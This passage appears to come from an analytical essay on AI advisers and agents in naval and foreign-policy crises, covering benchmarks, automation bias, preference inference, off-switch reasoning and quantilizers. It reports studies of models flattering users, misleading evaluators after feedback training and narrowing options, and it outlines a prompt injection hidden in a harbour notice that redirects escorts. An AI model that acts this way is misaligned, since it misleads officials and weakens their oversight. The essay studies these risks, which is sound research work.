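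The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 per cent of the items right. Across the main group of models, the models' briefs met 58 per cent of requirements when one document stated the answer, 49 per cent when the model had to combine several facts, and 33 per cent when it had to infer a planning judgement. The briefs met 72 per cent of the requirements about limits on the operation, but only 31 per cent of those about what the commander still needed to find out. So the models were worst at roughly the work that Goldfarb and Lindsay assign to people.

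Human planners might not have done much better. Nobody asked them to write briefs for comparison, partly because a team needs a week or more for each one. Another model graded the briefs, and its grades matched those of four expert planners about as often as the planners' grades matched each other, though that agreement was only moderate. Most of the researchers work for Scale AI, which sells planning software to the military.

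The most worrying result for anyone who relies on officials to catch an adviser's mistakes is that about 60 per cent of the missed requirements were plain omissions, while under 2 per cent involved incorrect or unsupported claims. An omitted risk is harder for a minister to spot than the propeller planes in RAND's plan were for the generals who rejected it, because the brief never mentions the risk. The briefs also contained three to five listed errors each, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact, but a reader would need to know the original documents to catch many of them.

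Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe what happened when American officers used such a tool in two exercises in July 2025. In a wargame at the Army War College, a team asked Donovan, Scale AI's planning assistant, for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked fine but ignored limits on resources. The team realised this thirty minutes into play, and one member still answered, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

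In the other exercise, student strategists had to respond to a Chinese cyberattack. Their proposal was far less aggressive than the model's first recommendation, as supporters of advice-only AI would hope. But neither the students nor the model brought up Taiwan, and the person running the exercise had to point out the omission. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such models can't reason about unprecedented situations. One exercise with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, can't establish that, and they call their evidence anecdotal. The exercise does show that an adviser can overlook the same thing as its users, in which case neither will correct the other.

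### Three options for the minister

Henry Kissinger joked that officials who want a particular policy present it as the option between nuclear war and surrender. An AI adviser can narrow a choice just as much without preferring any policy. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) warns of AI systems that determine which options reach a commander.

Suppose the adviser drafts five hundred plans for the strait, scores each by the number of safe passages in thirty days, and shows the minister the three with the highest scores. Here are six of the plans, with invented scores.

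| Plan | Ships per 100 that arrive unharmed | Shown to the minister? |
|---|---|---|
| Strike every battery on the coast | 99 | Yes |
| Strike the nearest batteries | 97 | Yes |
| Escort ships and fire first on nearby batteries | 96 | Yes |
| Escort ships and fire only if attacked | 94 | No |
| Escort ships and open talks | 93 | No |
| Open talks | 85 | No |

An AI adviser gives a minister three plans, all of which start by firing on the rival's coast. She dislikes war, so she picks the third, which is the mildest. The decision to fire first was made when the AI cut the list to three, though she may feel that she overruled it by rejecting its top two plans. She would have chosen the plan it left out, which used escorts that fire only if attacked.

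She could ask about ordinary escorts, because everyone in the ministry has heard of them. The danger is greater when the missing option is unfamiliar, or when she has only ten minutes to decide. Searching through more plans may also make the list less varied, because the three best of five thousand could easily be versions of the same strike. The software could instead show the best plan of each kind, but somebody has to define the kinds, and "escorts" might include the plan to fire first.

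### When approval becomes the proxy

An AI adviser has to be trained on some measure of good advice, and the easiest one to collect is whether users liked the advice. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become far too flattering. The company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and later said this had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery.

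Myra Cheng and colleagues tested eleven models in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). The models endorsed what users had done 50 per cent more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 people, those who got flattering answers about a personal conflict became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the flattering model more and rated its answers as better, so training on their ratings would make a model more flattering. A minister who asks whether a rival state is to blame is asking a fairly similar question, although the conflicts in the study were between friends and relatives.

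Training an adviser on an official's approvals can also weaken the review that is supposed to make its advice safe. Suppose half of the adviser's plans are flawed, and the official approves every sound plan and catches nine in ten of the flawed ones. About 9 per cent of the approved plans are then flawed. Suppose the adviser is then trained on those approvals until most of its flaws are ones the official tends to miss. If half of its plans are still flawed but he catches only three in ten of those, about 41 per cent of the approved plans are flawed. His approval rate has also risen from 55 to 85 per cent, which the ministry would probably report as an improvement.

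Those numbers are invented, but Jiaxin Wen and colleagues observed a similar effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). After training on human feedback, models got better at convincing people who had a few minutes to check each answer, but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24 per cent on reading questions and 18 per cent on programming.

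A model can also change what the official wants. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people discuss political issues with 19 models. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by as much as 51 per cent, and a well-chosen prompt increased it by as much as 27 per cent. The most effective approach was to pack the conversation with factual claims, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Cabinet ministers may be harder to persuade than members of the public, but they are used to treating a brief full of facts as a sign of good work.

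### Do people defer to the machine?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that the advice is good. Both have contributed to deaths. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile system's automated identification contributed to two accidents that killed three allied airmen. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard after disregarding what their combat system showed.

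Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person saw partly hidden pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile. An AI or a human analyst then gave advice, which the researchers made right or wrong at random, and the person could change their answer.

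People switched in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. With an AI adviser, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. A moderate background in AI may therefore make people more trusting, though the differences are modest. Switching wasn't necessarily a mistake, since the advice was often right.

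*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. When the AI was wrong on the easier pictures, the cadets switched to its answer about 8 per cent of the time and the public about 18 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as skill in the practice rounds.

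They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but this figure is doubtful. The number of trials equals the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed with the person. The analysis therefore probably counted people who were right from the start and stayed right as rejecting good advice.

In both aircraft experiments, people gave their own answer before they heard the AI's. The team at the Army War College asked the AI first, as a busy staff often will, and then had trouble abandoning its plan. The experiments may therefore understate how much people defer in an office where the AI writes the first draft.

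Soldiers may also be warier of AI when lives are at stake. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, used a replica of a real targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were less willing to approve a strike based on information from the AI than from human intelligence officers, especially if many civilians might die. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, adds that more detailed information removed this gap and that the team found no automation bias. This is good evidence against the idea that soldiers approve whatever a machine suggests. But removing the gap is only an improvement if the AI is right as often as the officers are.

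### Fifty targets a day

Shereshevsky worries more about speed. He imagines a human staff that identifies a hundred lawful targets in a year and an AI that finds fifty in a day. One lawyer who reviewed all fifty in an eight-hour shift would have less than ten minutes for each.

The law of war allows armies to strike lawful targets but doesn't require it, and armies have often struck fewer than the law allowed because they couldn't find or hit them all. Slowness was an unstated constraint, and faster advice removes it even if every recommendation is accurate and legal. Shereshevsky presents this as theory and admits that an army without AI advisers might cause as much destruction.

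Faster systems also need fewer people. Kahn and colleagues describe an American corps that used the Maven targeting system with twenty staff and performed about as well as a cell of more than two thousand had in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The smaller staff leaves far fewer people who might notice a mistake or object. In *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (Washington Technology, 2026), a former senior military official says that demands for new targets grow as a war goes on. The article found little evidence that the Pentagon was keeping its AI users sharp, or even monitoring how the tools affected them.

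### Rival advisers, dissent and training

A ministry could ask a different model to argue against the first one's plan. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had two models argue for opposite answers to questions about a story that the human judges couldn't read. The judges chose correctly 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without help. But each question had a right answer in the text. A debate could expose a false claim about the rival's missiles, but it couldn't establish how much weight the plan should give to a sailor's life.

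Rival advisers may also share gaps. Every model in the mission analysis test did worst on judgements it had to infer, and omissions made up a similar share of failures for nearly all of them. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues released every graded brief, so others could check how often one model includes what another leaves out.

In 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that people assigned to argue against a group stimulated less original thinking than people who really disagreed. An AI told to object to every plan would have the same problem, and officials might soon learn to skip its objections.

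An adviser could instead state its assumptions, such as giving no value to deaths on the coast, and the point at which its recommendation would change. But Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Denzel (2026) similarly worries in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not* about plausible plans that hide where somebody needs to make a judgement. A short list of what the adviser left out would probably help more than a long explanation, but none of these studies tested that on people who make foreign policy.

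The cadets' results suggest that training users works, although the cadets were also better than the public at identifying aircraft, and took the test three years later. Their caution also depended on the adviser being described accurately. They switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described it as extensively tested, even though its advice was right or wrong at random. Wilcox and Metcalf want planners to think about a problem before consulting the AI, and to practise making models fail. Thinking first may be necessary, but it evidently isn't enough. Instructors had discouraged the War College team from using AI at the outset, and the first plan the team requested still anchored its thinking.

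### When an adviser is wrong, and when an agent is

Suppose neither an AI adviser nor an AI agent knows that the foreign minister has privately promised to keep warships out of an ally's waters. If the adviser proposes a route through those waters, an officer who knows about the promise can reject it. The agent would send the ships before an officer could review the route, and the ministry would learn what had happened from the ally.

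Advice gives people a chance to stop an error before it does harm. But a strike that a minister orders on an AI's advice is as irreversible as one an agent launches, so an agent that reroutes escorts may be safer than an adviser that recommends strikes. The risk depends on how much damage the action can do and whether anyone has the time and knowledge to stop it.

Agents also make many choices that no one reviews. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) describes how agents built on language models break an instruction into smaller goals and rank them as circumstances change. Memory of earlier tasks can alter the ranking, so an agent may act differently in two situations that look the same to an observer. An official who approved the instruction "protect the convoy" hasn't approved all the smaller goals the agent derives from it.

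An official who signs an order on an AI's advice may take the blame for a decision she barely controlled, for example if she had ten minutes and three options. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash. People can also blame the machine, and the Australian Army Research Centre describes a fear that soldiers who can do this will take less care. Responsibility still looks simpler with an adviser than with an agent, because an official signed the order. When an agent acts, nobody has approved the particular act, so responsibility has to fall on whoever deployed the agent and set its limits.

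If a system logs an agent's actions, investigators can trace its mistakes. An adviser's worst mistake may be failing to show anyone a particular plan, which is harder to trace. Suppose an AI adviser generates 500 plans and shows a minister three, and she approves one that leads to a disastrous strike on the coast. Investigators would find her signature and the three options, but unless the software had saved the other 497 plans, they couldn't tell what she might have chosen instead.

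## What can be done if the objective cannot be fully written?

An AI adviser needs an objective to choose which plans to show officials, even when people make every decision. An agent that reroutes escorts at night needs one for every move. Nobody can fully write down the national interest, but a government could score plans on several measures at once, let the system learn from past decisions, or build in uncertainty about what officials want so that the system checks with them. The government could also restrict the system's search for plans, or explain the purpose of a task and let the system work out the rest.

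### Scoring harm on several criteria

The Netherlands already scores threats against a list of national interests. In 2007 its government approved a security strategy based on multi-criteria analysis, which rates each threat on several measures and then combines the ratings, according to Pruyt and Wijnmalen (2010). The government still bases its security strategy on the results.

The National Network of Safety and Security Analysts had experts rate more than 60 scenarios, from wildfires to the disintegration of NATO, for its *National Risk Assessment of the Kingdom of the Netherlands 2022*. The experts estimated the harm to six interests: territorial security, physical safety, economic security, ecological security, social and political stability, and the international legal order. The interests have eighteen criteria in total, each graded from A for limited harm to E for catastrophic harm.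 Fewer than ten deaths is an A and more than 10,000 is an E, and the cutoffs between grades increase tenfold at each step.

The experts also estimated how likely each scenario was within five years. The analysts didn't multiply likelihood by harm, but left policymakers to decide whether to prepare first for the most likely threats or the most harmful ones.

Combining the grades into one rating for harm requires weights. *Working with scenarios, risk assessment and capabilities* (Van der Horst, Pruyt, Wijnmalen and colleagues, 2012) describes how the Dutch set them when their method had five interests and ten criteria. Every criterion had the same weight, and each grade counted three times as much as the one below it, so A was worth 1, B 3, C 9, D 27 and E 81.

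Giving criteria equal weight can favour one interest over another. Physical safety had three criteria and the economy only one, so physical safety counted three times as much. Equal weights can also put a price on a life. In the 2022 grades, the boundary between A and B is ten deaths or €50 million in costs, and the boundary between D and E is 10,000 deaths or €50 billion. If the two criteria have equal weight, one death counts the same as €5 million.

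Van der Horst and colleagues call equal weighting a methodological choice and describe tests of how much it matters. One test gives equal weight to the five interests instead of the ten criteria. The example below uses invented grades to show how that would affect two options for the strait. Both options score zero on the other six criteria.

| Criterion | Interest | Harm from escorts | Harm from a strike |
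|---|---|---|---|
| International position | Territorial security | none (0) | D (27) |
| Deaths | Physical safety | A (1) | C (9) |
| Serious injuries | Physical safety | A (1) | C (9) |
| Costs | Economic security | D (27) | B (3) |
| **Average over ten criteria** | | **2.9** | **4.8** |
| **Average over five interests** | | **5.5** | **4.5** |

By the standard method, escorts do less harm than the strike. Giving each interest equal weight reverses this ranking without changing the estimates, because it doubles the weight on the cost of months of escorts.

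The Dutch also tested four other sets of weights, originally meant to reflect the range of values in Dutch society. A government research centre could not confirm that they did, but the analysts sensibly kept them to find scenarios whose importance depends on the weights. If escorts rank above a strike under every set of weights that any minister would defend, ministers can rank the two options without agreeing on the weights. Otherwise, they know that the ranking depends on which weights they choose.

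The method is less reliable when an AI searches for plans that score well. The Dutch experts grade a few dozen scenarios written by people, but a system that generates 10,000 plans will find some that cause harm the criteria don't record. The network's scoring guidelines, *Leidraad risicobeoordeling Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid, 2022), measure damage to the country's international position by counting visible reactions, such as large demonstrations, expelled diplomats and boycotts. A plan to sabotage a freighter in a friendly port would score zero harm on that criterion if nobody found out, because there would be no reactions to count.

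The Dutch definition of physical safety covers people in the kingdom and their surroundings, so a ministry that copied it might not count deaths on the rival's coast. Ministries can add criteria for what the definition omits, but if every criterion has equal weight, each addition reduces the weight of the others.

### Learning from past decisions

A government might avoid choosing weights by having an AI infer them from what earlier governments did. This technique, called inverse reinforcement learning, starts with behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published some of the first algorithms for it in 2000.

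For the strait, analysts would describe the options in each past crisis by features such as the number of ships saved and the risk of war. The software would start with a guessed weight for each feature and calculate what a government with those weights would have chosen. It would then adjust the weights until its predictions matched the actual choices as closely as possible.

This resembles Krasner's method of inferring the national interest from what leaders consistently preferred, except that a computer does the fitting. Jack Carlson did an early version by hand when he estimated how much the Air Force valued a pilot's life.

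The results depend heavily on what the AI assumes about officials' mistakes. Suppose a past government ordered a strike that it expected to save 20 ships but that carried a 5 per cent risk of war. If officials knew the risk and acted consistently, they must have valued avoiding a war at no more than 400 ships, because 5 per cent of 400 is 20. But if they wrongly believed that the risk was 1 per cent, they could have valued avoiding a war at up to 2,000 ships. An AI that assumed they knew the true risk would infer the 400-ship limit in both cases, and so might underestimate how much they cared about avoiding war.

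Analysts can use a model that allows for leaders' mistakes. This improves on Krasner's method because analysts can then conclude that leaders failed to achieve what they wanted. But someone has to specify which mistakes leaders tend to make. For example, a government that seeks peace incompetently can behave exactly like one that wants war. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that behaviour alone can't separate what people want from how they err, and that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem.

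A diplomatic record is particularly difficult to learn from. Congress authorised force in Vietnam after a report of an attack that almost certainly never happened, so its vote shows how it would respond to an attack, not how much fighting it wanted. Other decisions, like the ministries' agreement on armed escorts, were compromises that matched nobody's preferences.

Governments also conceal what they do. President Kennedy's promise to remove American missiles from Turkey stayed out of the public record for years, and an AI that learned from that record would have put too little weight on compromise. Access to classified files would help, but officials leave their real reasons out of documents they expect others to read.

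Some options are also missing because nobody could carry them out. A government whose navy has no minesweepers can't send any, but that doesn't mean it objects to sending them.

Inverse reinforcement learning is more promising for rerouting escorts, because a navy can draw on thousands of similar decisions by experienced captains and soon learns whether each convoy arrived. For larger decisions, an adviser could ask ministers whether they agree with the inferred weights. For example, it could tell them that their last six decisions make sense only if they value a sailor's life at a particular amount. They might well be appalled, and then correct either the weight or their policy.

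### Leaving the AI unsure what its principal wants

An AI that treats its inferred weights as certain has no reason to check them. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues proposed an alternative in 2016 that researchers now call an assistance game. A person and a machine work towards the same objective, but only the person knows what it is. The machine starts with a range of possible objectives and narrows them down by watching the person or asking questions. If a naval officer keeps moving the escorts away from an ally's coast, the machine treats this as evidence about what the officer wants.

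In a later paper, *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed whether such a machine would let people switch it off. The machine can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. They proved that if the person always decides correctly, a machine that is unsure never does worse on average by letting the person decide, and usually does better.

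Suppose an agent finds a new route for the escorts. The route is worth 10 points if it fits what officials want and −20 if it doesn't, perhaps because it would offend an ally. Cancelling it is worth zero. If the agent is 80 per cent sure that the route is good, using it immediately is worth

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4

If it asks an official who is always right, she approves the good route and cancels the bad one, so asking is worth

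0.8 × 10 = 8

Asking therefore gains 4 points, and the gain shrinks as the agent becomes more confident. The last column of the table shows how often the official can err, in either direction, before asking stops being worthwhile.

| Confidence that the route is good | Best result without asking | Result of asking a perfect official | Gain from asking | Highest worthwhile error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
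| 60% | 0 (cancel) | 6 | 6 | 43% |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 4 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 1 | about 10% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

Questions also take up the official's time. If each one subtracts 2 points, the agent should ask when it is 60 or 80 per cent confident and go ahead without asking when it is 95 per cent confident. This is useful when an agent makes hundreds of choices a night, because it sends people only the questions where their answer is likely to matter.

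But the calculation assumes that the agent's confidence is justified. Suppose the official is tired and wrong 15 per cent of the time. An agent that is 95 per cent sure that the route is good will go ahead without asking her. If routes like this one are good only 60 per cent of the time, going ahead loses 2 points on average, while asking her would have gained 3.9.

A worse failure occurs when the agent doesn't consider the right objective at all, because uncertainty gives it a reason to defer only if the truth is among the possibilities it considers. For example, the foreign minister has privately promised to keep warships out of an ally's waters. If none of the objectives the agent considers possible gives those waters any importance, it can be completely sure of a route through them. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that errors in how programmers set up an agent's uncertainty can remove its reason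 to obey a shutdown order.

The assistance game also assumes that the principal knows the objective, even if she can't write it down. That may be reasonable for an officer who can recognise a bad route. It is much less reasonable for a cabinet whose ministers disagree, or for a government that has deliberately not decided whether it would defend Taiwan. An agent that asked about Taiwan would get a different answer from each minister, or no answer, however many questions it asked.

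### Choosing from the better ordinary plans

All the methods so far are meant to improve the objective. The quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, instead limits how hard the system pursues an objective that is assumed to be wrong somewhere. It takes a set of ordinary plans, such as those that competent naval staff would write, and ranks them by score. It then keeps a fixed share from the top, such as the best tenth, and picks one at random.

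A quantilizer that picks at random from the best tenth of ordinary plans is at most ten times as likely to choose any given plan as a system that picks at random from all of them. Its expected harm is therefore at most ten times that of picking from all the ordinary plans. If one ordinary plan in 10,000 would start a war, the quantilizer's chance of starting one is at most one in 1,000. This limit holds even if the score ignores war, which makes it attractive when people can't list everything they care about.

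The simulator described earlier had a rare fault that gave one plan in 1,000 an undeserved 50 points. Here is how a quantilizer would do with 1,000 plans scored by that simulator, compared with choosing the plan with the top score.

| How the system chooses | True worth, sound simulator | True worth, rare fault | Chance of a faulty winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all plans | 0 | 0 | 0.1% |
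| At random from the best 10% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1% |
| At random from the best 1% | 1.9 | 1.7 | 10% |
| The highest score | 2.3 | 1.0 | 63% |

If the simulator is sound, the protection is unnecessary, and choosing from the best tenth gives up nearly half of what the highest-scoring plan would achieve. If the simulator has the fault, both quantilizers do better than the system that takes the highest score. Choosing from the best 1 per cent works better here than choosing from the best 10 per cent, but could be much worse if the fault were more common. The staff still have to guess how cautious to be, as they did when deciding how many plans to search.

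The bigger weakness is that the guarantee depends on how safe the ordinary plans are. In 1962, the most senior military officers in the United States wrote plans to stage attacks and blame Cuba. If planning staff in the strait case often propose strikes, and one ordinary plan in fifty would start a war, the quantilizer's chance of starting one could be as high as one in five. A language model could generate the ordinary plans by imitating what people have written, but it would also reproduce their bad plans.

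Repeated choices also weaken the protection. If a disaster requires three bad decisions in a row, and the agent picks each from the best tenth of its options, the disaster can become up to a thousand times as likely as with ordinary decisions. An agent that reroutes escorts every night makes far more than three decisions. It could avoid this multiplication by drawing once at random from complete plans for the month, but then it could not adjust each night's route in response to events.

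Ministers may also find it hard to defend a plan that a computer picked at random. An adviser could instead draw three plans at random from the best tenth and let the minister choose. She would be up to three times as likely to be shown a harmful plan as with a single draw, but she could reject it. The three plans would probably also vary more than the three highest-scoring ones.

### Telling a subordinate what the task is for

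Armies have worked with incomplete instructions for longer than AI developers have. An order can't cover everything that might happen after the fighting starts, so an American commander also writes a statement of intent. *Defining “Soldier Intent” in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context* (Holder, 2017) quotes the Army's definition, under which the statement gives the operation's purpose, its key tasks and the conditions that define the end state. If the plan fails, subordinates can choose another way to reach that end state. The statement should be short enough for people two levels below the commander to remember.

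A government could write something similar for an agent in the strait:

*Merchant ships should be able to use the strait without a war. We have succeeded when normal traffic returns and shipowners expect it to last. Avoiding war matters more than reopening quickly, and keeping our allies' confidence matters more than saving money.*

This is only 42 words, but it would help in situations that nobody foresaw. If an ally objected to the escorts' route, the agent could tell that a longer and more expensive one was better. The agent would also have a reason not to prevent attacks by emptying the strait, because normal traffic is part of the goal.

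A field experiment by Lawrence Shattuck, described by Holder, suggests that a statement like this is still easy to misunderstand. Battalion commanders wrote orders with statements of intent, and their company commanders planned from them. Shattuck then gave the company commanders unexpected news, for example that the enemy had blocked their mission or that they had finished early, and asked what they would do. The battalion commanders thought the response matched their intent in only 17 of 32 cases, and 6 of those 17 weren't very good matches. Officers who had worked together for longer did not do significantly better. Some officers disagreed about what basic terms such as "delay" meant.

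The officers in Shattuck's test had the same training and belonged to the same army, so a language model might do worse. But a model can ask many more questions than a captain can ask a colonel without causing annoyance. Nobody gave a current model the test alongside the officers, so it isn't clear which would do better.

Holder also reports a study by Jennifer Winner and colleagues in which statements of intent that gave priorities, such as how to weigh risk against cost, produced better shared understanding and adaptation than statements that prescribed particular actions. This supports the last sentence of the statement for the strait. However, "avoiding war matters more than reopening quickly" doesn't specify how much more. If it means that no delay justifies any added risk of war, the agent should recall the escorts, because sending warships always adds some risk. Otherwise, the agent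 again needs a weight for the risk of war relative to delay.

### Can an order in plain English be precise enough?

Freestone argues in *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command* that ordinary language is the wrong medium for commanding machines. Programmers write in languages where each expression has one meaning and the program contains all the information the computer needs. When people talk, they leave much out and rely on the listener to supply it. Asking an agent to book a flight for "next Wednesday", for example, doesn't tell it which Wednesday.

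One of Freestone's military examples is the charge of the Light Brigade in 1854. The British commander wanted his cavalry to stop the Russians from removing captured guns that he could see from a hill. The cavalry couldn't see those guns, so they charged a different and much stronger position. They needed to know what he could see, and better grammar in the order wouldn't have helped much.

Freestone also cites military researchers who describe avoiding casualties as an implicit intent, something commanders assume without saying. RAND missed this limit when it designed its bomber plan. Freestone concludes that AI models will improve but the language people use to command them won't, so armies should restrict the models to low-stakes work such as translation and summaries. The models shouldn't issue orders, and a person should approve any output that leads to action outside the system.

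The argument about ambiguity is fair, but precise language doesn't solve the problem either. The thirty-day count of safe passages and RAND's bomber model were both precise, yet the bomber model left out the crews. A vague instruction that an agent interprets sensibly can work better than an exact one that omits something important.

Freestone's security argument is harder to answer. A conventional program keeps instructions separate from data, while a language model receives both as text. A rival could hide a sentence in a harbour notice telling the agent to send the escorts elsewhere, and the agent might obey it. Even a perfect statement of intent would not prevent this if the agent can't tell who wrote its instructions.

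### Repeating the task back

Armies reduce misunderstanding with the back-brief, in which subordinates explain in their own words what they think the commander wants and how they plan to achieve it. An agent in the strait might report that it intends to send the escorts through an ally's waters from two in the morning. An officer who knows about the foreign minister's promise could then stop the agent, even if she hadn't thought of the promise when she wrote the order.

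Freestone recommends back-briefs as a minimum safeguard for agents that plan or analyse, but warns that they slow everything down and can't ensure that an agent does what it said it would. If the agent's summary leaves out the route, the officer also can't recognise a problem with it.

Future planning systems may test many courses of action in a simulator, but the simulator needs a way to judge them, and at present programmers have to enter the commander's intent by hand. *How a machine can understand the command intent* (Schadd, Sternheim and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that interprets a commander's intent, written in the commander's own words, shows its interpretation as a back-brief, and turns the intent into a measure of effectiveness that a computer can calculate. Platoon commanders from the Dutch 11th Airmobile Brigade were pleasantly surprised by how well it interpreted their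 intent and liked the feedback.

The commanders' approval is encouraging about interpretation, but it doesn't show that the measure would select good plans. A platoon usually has a few dozen soldiers and a task such as taking a bridge, so its commander can describe success fairly completely. Once the tool has turned intent into a number, a simulator can search for plans that score well by exploiting whatever the number leaves out. The back-brief would help more if it also showed the commander the highest-scoring plan.

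### Commanding agents instead of using them

In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Nichols (2026) is much more optimistic than Freestone about delegating by intent. He wants the Pentagon to organise agents into units under human commanders, qualify them on real missions and run them on models that the units control. A commander would give the agents his intent and let them continue when they lose contact. The commander would own all the risk, because an agent can't answer for what it does. Freestone agrees on that point and notes that nobody can court-martial an AI.

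Nichols bases this partly on his own experience. Since 2023 he has run a group of agents in his basement, which now look for underpriced computer hardware and buy it before resellers can. He says he learned how to convey intent to them by trial and error. A hobbyist can do that because a bad purchase costs a limited amount of money and he soon finds out about it. A government can practise rerouting escorts in much the same way, but it can't use trial and error to learn how to give good orders for a war.

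His case for qualifying agents task by task is stronger. In the published test results he cites, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts, yet failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. A commander who judged the model by its hardest success would badly misjudge it. But the results also make any qualification less reassuring, because an agent that has passed fifty tests may still fail at a task that looks easier.

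Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Synthesized Command & Control*, propose building a commander's intent and operational limits into the system, so that they apply continuously instead of depending on occasional human approval. This suits an agent that works faster than anyone can supervise, but it works only for limits that somebody has managed to state, so the problem of unstated limits remains.

### Dividing the work into tasks that people can check

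Delegating by intent gives a machine a whole mission. Pozniak and Sania would instead divide foreign policy into small tasks, test a system on each, and have people combine the results. They describe five kinds of task, which would look something like this in the strait.

| Task | What the AI would produce | What testers could check |
|---|---|---|
| Map the actors and their constraints | A list of governments, shipowners and militias, with what each wants | Whether it left anyone out and marked what is uncertain |
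| Detect signs of escalation | A warning that the rival is moving missiles, with evidence | How often such warnings prove false |
| Generate options | A list that includes escorts, a strike and talks | Whether each option is legal and some avoid escalation |
| Review draft language | Notes on vague clauses in an agreement | Whether it found every obligation |
| Monitor compliance | A record of who has kept the agreement | Whether it handles conflicting reports consistently |

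Each task would have a card that sets out the scenario, the evidence available, how that evidence might mislead, and when the right answer is "I don't know". The card would also separate what a test can score directly from what experts must judge and what nobody can settle. Pozniak and Sania want testers to compare people alone, the model alone and the two together, so a ministry can see whether the model improves on what its staff already do.

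None of these tasks requires a complete definition of the national interest. An AI can list options without a figure for how many ships are worth a one per cent higher chance of war, provided that it doesn't rank the options or omit any without disclosing it. Testing whether the list includes options that avoid escalation would also catch an adviser that offered a minister only military strikes.

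The method is slow because the result of every task goes to a person, so it suits negotiating a treaty over months better than deciding about a convoy that sails tonight. Good results on the separate tasks also don't guarantee a good policy. Suppose one system reports that the rival is moving missiles and another lists a strike among the legal options. Both could pass their tests, but neither was asked whether the rival is moving the missiles because it expects a strike. An official combining the reports would have to think of that question herself and have time to send it back for an answer.
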